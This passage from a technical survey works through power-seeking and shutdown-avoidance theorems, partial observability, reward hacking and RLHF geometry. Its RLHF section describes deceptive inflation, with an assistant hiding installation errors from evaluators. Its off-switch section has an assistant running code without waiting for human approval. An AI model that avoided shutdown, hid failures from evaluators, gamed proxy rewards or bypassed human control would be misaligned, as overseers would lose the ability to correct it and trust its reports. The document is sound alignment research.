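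Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more, some options can be best more often than others. If the desires are also normally distributed with equal variance, the standard deviation of an option's expected value is proportional to

$$\|P\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P(W)^2},$$

where $P(W)$ is the probability that the option leads to world $W$. This is largest for an option with a certain outcome. Suppose two options have certain outcomes and a third is a fair coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss is best about 30% of the time, and each certain option about 35%, because averaging two values makes an extreme result less likely. Random desires therefore favour choices that leave less to chance.

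Gallow finds two other biases. The first is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Changing its desires is worthwhile only if that produces the best of the three possible worlds, so if the values of all three worlds have the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. The second bias is towards having more choices later. If someone offers the agent five prizes on successive days and the game ends when it takes one, it declines the first with probability 4/5.

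These biases fall well short of the usual claim that most goals lead to a pursuit of survival, resources and technology. Improving its own mind might leave more to chance, for instance, because the agent cannot predict what it would then decide. Having more choices later also differs from survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. With at most two rounds and normally distributed desires, playing is the better first move about 64% of the time. (This counts death in each round as a separate outcome.)

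Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to earn it, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure.

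Many options can begin the same way, so the result about pairs of options is less damaging than it may seem. If 999 of 1,000 equally promising plans start by acquiring resources, the agent will almost certainly do so, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The likelihood of each first action depends on how many plans begin with it and how uncertain those plans are. Discussing a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that having many plans after an action makes it more likely to be chosen, but that their unpredictability makes it less likely, and that he has "no idea" which effect would be larger in a given decision.

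Independence is the least realistic of Gallow's assumptions. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with a million paperclips about equally, so adding near-copies of a world should hardly affect its choices. Gallow asks critics which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney keeps the symmetry between outcomes but drops independence, and still proves that some kinds of power are convergent goals. He notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But he does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

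The bias towards keeping one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner's own criticism does not depend on how we count. In the 2023 note that calls his blog post practically irrelevant to alignment, he explains that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. Reward usually serves to determine how training changes the network.

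A basic policy-gradient method shows what he means. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the method updates the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $G$ is the return that followed. A high return makes the action more likely in future. The network need not represent the reward or aim for it. Suppose every action in state 2 of the two-state example earns 1, but the agent begins with such a strong tendency to stay in state 1 that it never leaves during training. Every return is zero, so the parameters never change. The agent ends training at vertex A, even though the reward function lies in the normal cone of B.

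Normal cones therefore show what a perfect optimiser of a reward function would do, which may differ from what training on that reward produces. Counting the reward functions designers might write also differs from counting the goals agents might acquire. But training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, so the reward is still evidence about what the agent learns. In the note, Turner recommends the later work on retargetability, which does not assume optimal policies.

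### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal, which may not be to maximise the training reward. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

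The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down. Rewards cannot be negative, and the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Let $r_T$ be that reward, and let $r$ be the reward of another state to which the agent can keep returning. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits if it does so, and assume the agent is patient enough that $V > 1$. If shutdown is optimal, then $r_T \geq Vr$, so $r_T > r$ unless both are zero. If the two rewards are then swapped, returning to the other state earns $V r_T$, which is more than the $r$ from shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown.

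The agent never visited either state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If there are $n$ suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown is paired with $n$ different goals that favour avoiding it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals then favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states. If the agent can remain in a state ten steps away, that state is suitable once the discount rate exceeds about 0.82.

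This result is the best reply so far to both Turner and Thorstad, because it uses learned goals and accounts for what training rules out. But it assumes that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, so it still relies on the counting measure, only over a smaller set. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also observes that the result replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

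How often shutdown is optimal depends heavily on the assumed distribution of rewards. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one state where the agent can stay, the discount rate is 0.9, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is optimal for only 5% of reward functions, because it gives a reward once while the alternative gives one repeatedly. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, shutdown is optimal for 95% of reward functions, because it prevents further negative rewards.

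The paper assumes that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to states it visited in training. The proof also needs a condition that the paper does not list, that the agent could not have entered the new region during training. If the agent could have entered it but never did, a swap that puts a high reward there may make staying out a mistake, and the swapped goal would then no longer fit the training behaviour.

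### Evidence about learned goals

Krakovna and Kramar ask for research on how often their assumptions hold, and Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. One useful experiment would be to train many copies of an agent on the same task with different random seeds, then offer each copy a choice between shutdown and a varying number of alternatives. If training picks compatible goals uniformly and the other assumptions hold, at least 1/2 of the copies should avoid shutdown when there is one alternative, at least 3/4 when there are three, and at least 9/10 when there are nine. If Thorstad is right, the share that avoids shutdown should depend mainly on what the agents learned in training, and adding alternatives should make little difference.

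The Dreamland dispute needs a different test, in which experimenters split one alternative into several that differ only in a detail, such as the colour of a room's walls. If this made agents more likely to avoid shutdown, their goals would distinguish outcomes that people consider equivalent. If it had no effect, counting states would overstate the number of real alternatives.

Both tests assume that the agents have goals. To check this, experimenters could block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the agent finds another. An agent that merely repeats what it did in training may still resist shutdown, but neither Gallow's model nor Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would explain why. *The Veto Variable* says it is an open question whether the most capable systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

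Evidence that agents avoid shutdown would not establish Thorstad's stronger premise about catastrophe. Experiments would also have to measure what agents will sacrifice to stay on or gain control, for example by making each additional option more harmful to someone else. They might find an agent that keeps its options open when doing so requires no sacrifice, as the theorems predict, but gives them up once they would hurt people, as Thorstad expects.

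## What survives when the agent cannot see the full state

Every theorem so far assumes the agent knows which state it is in. A robot with a narrow camera or a program with access to only part of a computer system usually doesn't. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a finite set of observations to an MDP, with a probability $Z(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. The agent chooses its actions using only the observations, while the reward still depends on the real state.

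A memoryless agent uses only its current observation, so its policy is a list of probabilities $\pi(a \mid o)$. An agent with memory can use everything it has observed and done. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) defines its policies as those of the underlying MDP that make the same choice after any two histories that look the same. Memory gives the agent no new occupancy measures in a fully observed MDP, but it can add many in a POMDP. How the theorems change under partial observation depends mostly on whether the agent has memory.

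### A blind agent

Suppose the two-state agent can see nothing, so both states produce the same observation. If it also has no memory, it has one number to choose: the probability $p$ of staying, which must be the same in both states. (Earlier, $p$ was the chance of switching out of state 1.) The flow equations give state 2 a share of $(1-p)/(3-2p)$, and the occupancy measure is

$$\frac{1}{3-2p}\,\big(p(2-p),\; (1-p)(2-p),\; p(1-p),\; (1-p)^2\big).$$

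As $p$ falls from 1 to 0, this point moves through the triangle along a curve from vertex A to vertex C. The curve never reaches B, where the agent switches in state 1 and stays in state 2.

Now suppose that only staying in state 2 earns a reward. The blind agent scores $p(1-p)/(3-2p)$. Both deterministic policies score 0, because an agent that always stays never leaves state 1, and one that always switches never stays in state 2. The best choice is $p = (3-\sqrt3)/2$, about 0.634, which scores about 0.134.

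A blind agent that remembers its first move does much better. It doesn't need to randomise. It switches once and then stays, which puts it at vertex B with a score of 1/2.

With full observability, the set of occupancy measures was convex because a memoryless policy could match any coin toss between two policies. This fails for a blind agent. An agent that tosses a coin between "always stay" and "always switch" has shares halfway between A and C. To match those shares without memory, it would have to switch 40% of the time in state 1 and every time in state 2, but a blind agent cannot tell the states apart.

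### Polynomial constraints

The curve consists of the points of the triangle where $x_1 x_4 = x_2 x_3$, which means that the ratio of staying to switching is the same in both states. More generally, Müller and Montúfar prove that if every policy visits every state with positive probability, the occupancy measures of memoryless policies are the points of the MDP's polytope that satisfy a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities. They give explicit formulas for these equations and inequalities when the observation probabilities are linearly independent.

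The constraints are simplest when each state always gives the same observation. For two states $s$ and $s'$ that look alike, and each action $a$,

$$\eta(s,a)\sum_{a'}\eta(s',a') = \eta(s',a)\sum_{a'}\eta(s,a').$$

Removing redundant ones leaves $(|\mathcal{S}|-|\mathcal{O}|)(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ equations, where $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the number of observations (one for the blind agent). Noisy observations can produce polynomials of higher degree.

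Expected reward is still linear in the occupancy measure, so only the shape of the feasible set has changed, but that is enough to make finding the best memoryless policy NP-hard in general. The formulation can still be useful. In *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, Müller and Montúfar (2022) applied a standard solver to these equations for random mazes in which the agent sees only the eight neighbouring cells. The solver found policies about as good as those from two other methods, and its running time grew more slowly with maze size. One of the other methods failed to converge on about 15% of problems with discount rates of 0.9999 or more.

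### How much randomness the agent needs

The best point on a curved set need not be a corner, but the amount of randomisation is still limited. In *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) divide the set into convex pieces. Reward is linear on each piece, so it has a maximum at a corner. They show that some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $|U|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ more actions, summed over all observations, than a deterministic one, where $U$ is the set of observations that more than one state can produce. In a maze with two such observations and four actions, the limit is six extra actions.

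*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh) sharpens the bound by showing that if $k$ states can produce an observation, the agent needs at most $k$ actions there. The proof resembles the one for constrained MDPs, which still works at a single observation because the action probabilities there form a polytope, even though the whole set is no longer convex. Given any policy, we look for new action probabilities at this observation that are at least as good in all $k$ states, judged by the policy's current action values. To find them, we maximise the value in one state while requiring no loss in the other $k-1$. This linear programme has $k-1$ constraints beyond the usual ones for probabilities, so it has a solution with at most $k$ positive entries. Since the new probabilities are no worse in any of these states, switching to them cannot lower the return.

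Sometimes the agent needs all $k$ actions. In an example from Montúfar and colleagues, a blind agent is in one of $n$ states and has $n$ actions. The action that matches the state gives a reward of $1$ and moves the agent to a random state, while any other action gives a reward of $-1$ and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that always picks the same action soon gets stuck. The best memoryless policy picks uniformly at random and succeeds once every $n$ steps on average. An agent with memory can try the actions in rotation, which succeeds once every $(n+1)/2$ steps on average without randomising.

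### Isolated optima

Every local maximum of a linear function on a polytope is also a global one, because the function increases along the straight line to any better point, but this can fail on a curve. Suppose the reward is −1 for staying in state 2, 0.3 for switching out of it, and 0 for everything else. Vertices A, B and C then score 0, −0.5 and 0.1. An agent that can see the state can improve on A by moving along the edge to C, since it never stays in state 2 on that edge. To get from A to C, a blind memoryless agent has to pass through policies that sometimes stay in state 2, and some of these score lower than both A and C. If it learns by small improvements and starts with $p$ above about 0.70, it will end at A.

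Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, generated random POMDPs and trained memoryless policies from 50 random starting points in each. The runs ended at almost identical values under full observability. Under partial observability they often did not, and problems with more states tended to have more distinct local optima. Giving the agent a limited memory narrowed the spread of values but did not eliminate it. This makes sense geometrically, because an agent with a few memory states is a memoryless agent whose observations include its memory. Its set of occupancy measures is larger but can still be curved.

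They also show that the best memoryless policy can depend on where the agent starts. In a fully observed MDP, the greedy policy is optimal from every starting state. But the blind agent described earlier, which earns a reward only for staying in state 2, should always stay if it starts there with probability 1/3 or more. If the probability is lower, it should randomise, by an amount that depends on the probability.

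### Belief states

With unlimited memory, the agent can keep track of how likely it is to be in each state. This list of probabilities is its belief $b$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; Z(o \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The expected reward for action $a$ under belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the beliefs are the states of a new MDP. This MDP is fully observable because the agent always knows its own belief. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) explains in its account of the classical theory that an optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the POMDP.

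Suppose the blind agent starts in state 2 with probability 1/10. Staying leaves its belief unchanged and switching reverses it, so the chance that it is in state 2 is always either 0.1 or 0.9. The belief MDP therefore has two states that work exactly like the original two, which restores the same triangle of occupancy measures. In terms of the real states, the corners are (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and approximately (0, 0.63, 0, 0.37).

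The set is again a polytope, but it is smaller than the quadrilateral available to an agent that sees the state. The missing policies include "stay in state 1 but switch out of state 2", which requires knowing the current state. The table gives the best scores when only staying in state 2 earns a reward.

| Agent | Always starts in state 1 | Starts in state 2 with probability 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
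| Blind, no memory | 0.134 | 0.175 |
| Blind, with memory | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Sees the state | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In most POMDPs, unlike this one, the number of possible beliefs grows with every step and may be infinite. The occupancy measures still form a convex set, but it can have infinitely many corners.

### The sequence form

Another way to restore linearity is to describe the agent's plan directly. Suppose there is a fixed number of steps. For each sequence of observations and actions, let its weight be the product of the probabilities with which the agent chooses those actions. For a blind agent with two steps, the weights satisfy

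$$x(\text{stay}) + x(\text{switch}) = 1, \qquad x(\text{stay},\text{stay}) + x(\text{stay},\text{switch}) = x(\text{stay}),$$

and a similar equation for sequences that begin with "switch". These equations are linear, so the non-negative solutions form a polytope, and its corners are the deterministic plans. Expected return is also linear: each weight is multiplied by the discounted reward for the last action, averaged over what the environment might have done. Game theorists call this description the sequence form.

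A memoryless agent must satisfy extra equations such as $x(\text{stay},\text{stay}) = x(\text{stay})^2$, because it cannot treat the second step differently from the first. The products in these equations create the curves.

The drawback is the number of weights. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, there are about 1.4 million, whereas a memoryless policy has two free parameters. Belief states avoid listing every history, but the general problem is still hard. Müller and Montúfar cite proofs that finding an optimal policy with memory is PSPACE-complete over a fixed number of steps, which probably makes it harder than any NP-complete problem. They also cite proofs that no algorithm can solve every case over an infinite number of steps.

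### Determinism

Joar Skalse, who proved many of the theorems on reward learning, lists their extension to partially observable environments as an open problem. Researchers have studied one case, learning rewards from human feedback. For the other theorems, the best test is to check which steps of the proofs still hold.

When the agent sees the state, some optimal policy is deterministic, and both proofs of this carry over to agents that see only part of the state but have memory. Dynamic programming on beliefs gives a policy that picks one action for each belief, and the sequence form gives a deterministic plan at a corner of a polytope. The theorem fails for memoryless agents, as the blind agent shows, but Müller and Montúfar recover part of it. Some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic at every observation that only one state can produce. If we vary only the action probabilities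 at such an observation, the return is a ratio of two linear functions, which reaches its maximum at a corner, where the agent always picks the same action. For the blind agent, $p$ affects the choice in both states, so the return is a ratio with a quadratic numerator and can peak between the corners.

### Counting under hidden labels

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem on power-seeking by comparing the best values in two sets of visit distributions, one of which contains a relabelled copy of the other. The comparison also works for curved sets. But in a POMDP, the sets contain only the visit distributions the agent can produce by acting on its observations, so one set may no longer contain a relabelled copy of the other.

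Suppose a patient agent can enter either room T, which represents shutdown, or a lobby with two doors. One door leads to room X and the other to room Y, in random order, and the agent can never leave T, X or Y. If the doors have labels, the agent can choose between X and Y. If the three rooms have rewards of 0, 8 and 10 in some order, the lobby is then better in four of the six arrangements, those where T doesn't have the highest reward.

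Without the labels, the agent ends up in X or Y with equal probability whatever it does in the lobby, so the lobby is worth the average of their rewards. When T has a reward of 8, the lobby is worth 5. The agent now prefers the lobby only when T has a reward of 0, so it prefers shutdown in four of the six cases. Under independent uniform rewards, the lobby's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as T's.

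The physical layout is as symmetrical as before. A permutation can turn "T for certain" into "X for certain", but the agent no longer has a policy that produces "X for certain". Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem does not help either. Although it is not stated in terms of states or observations, its condition must fail here, because the theorem would otherwise imply that at least half of the arrangements favour the lobby, and fewer than half do.

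The result holds again if the agent can recognise a room from inside and go back to try the other door. A patient agent will then end up in whichever of X and Y it prefers, and the count is again four to two in favour of the lobby. So partial observability weakens the argument most when the agent must commit before it can find out where its options lead, and only a little when it can explore at little loss and reverse its moves.

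### Proxies for an agent that sees less

Skalse and colleagues proved that two non-constant reward functions are either hackable or equivalent on any set of policies that contains an open set. When two states look alike, a memoryless agent must choose each action with the same probability in both. The set of memoryless policies therefore contains no open set, and the theorem does not apply as stated.

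Its conclusion still holds for the set of all memoryless policies, though, by an argument that uses no polytope. Returns are continuous ratios of polynomials, so a non-constant return is not flat on any region. Suppose policies A and B tie under one reward function, but B is better under the other. A small change that raises A's return under the first reward function, or lowers B's, makes the pair of reward functions hackable. No such change exists only if A is a local maximum of that return and B is a local minimum. In that case some policies have returns above the tied value and others have returns below it, and a policy C on the boundary between the two groups also ties with A and B. A small change to C can move its return either way. C's return under the second reward function differs from A's or B's, so comparing a slightly changed C with that policy gives a reversal. An unhackable pair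 must therefore rank all memoryless policies identically.

Two reward functions can be equivalent more easily when the agent cannot see the full state. With full observability, they must be the same up to shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A blind agent has fewer policies on which they could disagree. In the door-counter example, the designers want the agent to spend time in state 2 but reward it for each switch out of state 1. For the blind agent, the true reward is $(1-p)/(3-2p)$ and the proxy is $(1-p)(2-p)/(3-2p)$. Both strictly decrease as $p$ rises, so they rank all its policies identically, which makes the door counter a perfect proxy for this agent even though it was hackable with full observability.

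With this safety, the blind agent can earn a true reward of at most 1/3 instead of 1/2. The safety disappears if the agent acquires memory, because it can then reach the whole triangle, including B and C, which the two reward functions rank in opposite orders. A proxy that has passed every test on a memoryless system may therefore fail on the same system with memory, even if its sensors are no better.

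### What a blind agent reveals

Observing an optimal agent at a corner of a polytope reveals only that its reward function lies in that corner's normal cone. On a smooth curve, each point is optimal for only one reward direction, so optimal behaviour can reveal more.

Recall the numbers $b$ and $c$, the advantages of vertices B and C over A. Their ratio and signs determine how a reward function ranks every policy in the triangle. If a blind memoryless agent optimally stays with a probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, then $b$ is positive and setting the derivative of its return to zero gives

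$$\frac{c}{b} = \frac{3 - 6p + 2p^2}{3(1-p)(2-p)} .$$

For example, an agent that stays exactly half the time must have $c = \tfrac29 b$. The observer can now rank all policies, including those that only a sighted agent could follow. Watching a sighted agent at B would show only that $b$ is positive and at least as large as $c$.

This depends on the observer knowing that the agent is blind, has no memory and is exactly optimal. If the observer mistakenly thinks the agent can see, its randomness looks like indifference or error. If the blind agent always stays or always switches, its behaviour again fits a wide range of rewards.

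### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In practice, the person who judges an AI system often sees less than the system does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the case where the system sees the full state but the evaluators see only observations. The evaluators' limited view doesn't change the system's occupancy polytope, but it causes problems with the reward the system learns.

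The evaluator sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares expected returns under that belief, with Boltzmann-rational noise. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen what really happened. If each state always gives the same observation, RLHF therefore learns to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the return the evaluator believes the system achieved, instead of the true return $J$.

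Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator too readily assumes that an empty log means no installation failed, training favours hiding the errors. They call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly optimal one and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average than the optimal one. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of a missing message, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that nobody wants. This is overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates the policy by less than the optimal one, but the policy's true return is lower.

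They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, provided that the truly optimal policy used for comparison does not also maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower.

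### Ambiguity in the return

Would it help to know exactly what the evaluator believes? Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the matrix that lists, for each sequence of observations, the probability the evaluator gives to each sequence of states. Write $\Gamma$ for the matrix that turns a reward function into the list of returns for all state sequences. Comparisons reveal the true returns $G$ only through $\mathbf{B}G$. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant and any element of

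$$\ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma ,$$

the changes that are invisible to the evaluator and that some reward function could produce.

In the first software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log assigns probability $w$ to the assistant having used the command. A learner can then infer only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values from the evaluator's comparisons. Raising the value of success with the command by $1-w$ and lowering the value of success without it by $w$ leaves every comparison unchanged. The learner could therefore place an arbitrarily high value on using the command, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

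Potential shaping does not affect which policy is best, because it is perpendicular to every direction within the occupancy polytope. The changes that an evaluator cannot see need not be perpendicular to these directions, so they can change which policy is best. Linear algebra is enough to find both kinds of change, without convexity.

The second condition, that a reward function could produce the change, sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the example with the overlong log, the evaluator cannot see some changes, but none of these is a sum of rewards for individual states, so the feedback determines the returns up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that when the ambiguity is gone, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

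The experiments used simulated evaluators to compare standard RLHF with a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs, in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while the informed learner found it in three cases. In one of those three, the theory still allowed several answers, and the paper attributes the success to luck.

Nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes this more manageable by assuming that people judge a trajectory by a limited number of features, and that its return is a weighted sum of the features' strengths. It characterises the ambiguity that remains in the inferred return and the "complete" belief models that leave no ambiguity. The learner still has to know the belief model.

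### The off-switch game

Partial observability also gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown that does not depend on polytopes or counting reward functions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it should act. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human is rational and knows at least as much as the robot, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

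*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In one example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files for a human. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0 to both.

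| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human knows that a request means modern code, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so an assistant that fully shares the human's goals bypasses the off switch half the time.

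Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's, and never needs to wait if the human's information adds nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when the human knows the full number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human has less control. Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it wait less, although this doesn't happen if it can report everything it has observed.

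The argument compares payoffs in a small game. It is linked to the theorem on determinism in one way: some optimal pair of policies is always deterministic because both sides receive the same payoff. Otherwise, it is closer to a counterexample than to the theorem on power-seeking. With a single shared payoff function, there is no dispute over how to weight possible goals, but also no measure of how common such situations are. The game lasts for one decision, asking the human carries no penalty, and the assistant's goals are correct. Acting without permission benefits the human in this game, which would not be true if the assistant had the wrong goals.

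## What survives when the reward depends on history

In a POMDP the agent may not see the state, but the reward still depends only on the current state and action. Many tasks don't fit this form. "Visit state 2 exactly once" depends on the whole trajectory. "Spend a quarter of your discounted time in state 2" depends on an average over possible trajectories, and too little time and too much time both count as failure. Adding memory to the state restores the geometry for "exactly once" but not for "a quarter of the time".

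### One visit

Suppose the two-state agent should be in state 2 for exactly one step. It can switch, switch back and then stay in state 1 forever, but no memoryless policy can do this. A memoryless policy that never leaves state 1 fails, and one that leaves it with positive probability will eventually leave again after any return, so its chance of success is also zero.

The successful agent has the shares $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac14)$. A memoryless agent that leaves state 1 with probability 2/3 at each step there, and always goes back on the next step, has the same shares, although it visits state 2 infinitely often. Every Markovian reward gives these two agents the same return, so none can rank the successful agent higher.

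### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes its internal state, or node, when certain events occur. The node determines which rewards the agent gets. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves to a second node when the robot picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward only in that node. The reward depends on history if the state is the robot's position alone. The node records the relevant part of that history, so the pairs of position and node are the states of an ordinary MDP.

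For the task of visiting state 2 exactly once, the machine needs three nodes, one each for zero, one, and more than one step spent in state 2. We can reward the agent for every step it takes while the count is one.

| State and count | "Stay" leads to | "Switch" leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 1, none | 2, one | 0 |
| 2, one | 2, several | 1, one | 1 |
| 1, one | 1, one | 2, several | 1 |
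| 2, several | 2, several | 1, several | 0 |
| 1, several | 1, several | 2, several | 0 |

The enlarged MDP has a five-dimensional polytope with eight corners, and the successful plan is the only optimal corner. Adding up the shares over the three counts projects the polytope onto the original triangle, where the plan lies on the edge AC, three quarters of the way from A to C. The plan looked like a random mixture only because the triangle leaves out the count.

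Every theorem about finite MDPs applies to the enlarged one. For instance, if policies can use the count, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Under the machine's reward, the successful agent scores 1/2 and the memoryless agent with the same shares scores 0.32, but every Markovian reward gives them equal scores. No Markovian reward is therefore equivalent to the machine's reward, so the theorem on unhackable rewards implies that every non-constant Markovian proxy for this task is hackable by an agent that can count.

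The machine gives the best plan the highest reward but does not rank the other plans by their chance of success. Because of discounting, an agent that returns to state 2 at time 20 loses only about a millionth of a unit. Some machines avoid this by ending the episode at accepting or rejecting nodes, which are optional in the definition that *RM-VLM* (2026) uses. Here, a second step in state 2 could lead to a rejecting node, but without a deadline there is no time at which success is certain.

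Finite memory also limits which rewards a reward machine can produce. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine can distinguish histories only by finitely many regular expressions, patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise. It can distinguish one visit from several, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that ordinary machines output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards. Noise makes a machine harder to learn from data, but it doesn't affect the polytope, because replacing each noisy reward with its average leaves expected returns unchanged.

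### A slice of the triangle

The occupancy measures that give state 2 a share of exactly 1/4 form a line segment across the triangle. Its ends are the points D and E from the example with the hazardous state, and E is also the occupancy measure of the agent that visits state 2 once. The rest of the segment lies in the interior. A linear function that is largest at an interior point must be constant on the triangle, so a reward function that makes the whole segment optimal makes every policy optimal.

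When the task is to spend an average of a quarter of the time in state 2, even a reward that depends on the whole trajectory cannot make all the successful plans optimal and no others. An agent can succeed by tossing a fair coin at the start and following either A, which never visits state 2, or B, which spends half its time there. If this plan is optimal under some reward, then A and B are too, because the average of their expected rewards can equal the maximum only if both do. But A and B each fail the task. A reward machine can still make one particular successful plan optimal, such as the single visit.

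We can still write the task as an objective to maximise. If $y$ is the share of time in state 2, the objective $f = -(y-\tfrac14)^2$ is largest exactly on the segment. Milosevic and Scherf study such nonlinear objectives by replacing $f$ near the current policy $\pi$ with a linear approximation, whose reward function is the gradient

$$r_\pi(s,a) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta(s,a)}\bigg|_{\eta=\eta^\pi}.$$

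Here the gradient is $-2(y-\tfrac14)$ for each action in state 2 and zero for each action in state 1. It rewards time in state 2 when the agent spends too little there ($y<\tfrac14$) and penalises it when the agent spends too much ($y>\tfrac14$).

An agent that fully optimises this reward keeps alternating between A and B, because the reward for state 2 is 1/2 at A, which makes B the best response, and −1/2 at B, which makes A the best response. Small steps work better because the reward shrinks as $y$ approaches 1/4. Milosevic and Scherf point out that standard policy-gradient methods already take small steps and penalise large changes, so they can use the local reward as they are. Unmodified Q-learning, which estimates optimal action values, fails because the Bellman optimality equation no longer describes the best policy.

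Normal cones therefore still give a local condition for optimality. A policy that maximises a smooth objective must also be optimal for its own local reward, since otherwise a small move towards a better policy would raise the objective. If the objective is concave, as $f$ is, this condition is also sufficient. But the local reward no longer determines which policy maximises the objective. On the segment, the local reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it.

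Without concavity, an agent that takes small steps can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Suppose the objective is $(y-0.2)^2$, which rewards being far from a share of 0.2. The best policy is B, with a value of 0.09, but an agent that starts below 0.2 moves to A, which is worth 0.04. Some optimal policy is still deterministic, because this objective is convex and a convex function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. With the concave objective $f$, however, every optimal memoryless policy has to randomise.

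### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ordering of deterministic policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

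Their main counterexample for sets of policies requires the agent to choose a different action in each of two states. In the two-state example, this makes "stay, switch" and "switch, stay" acceptable and the other two policies unacceptable. If the agent sometimes starts in state 2, the polytope is a quadrilateral and the acceptable policies are opposite corners. The diagonals cross, so a reward that put both acceptable corners above both unacceptable ones would have to give the crossing point two different values. This argument holds even if the acceptable policies do not have to tie.

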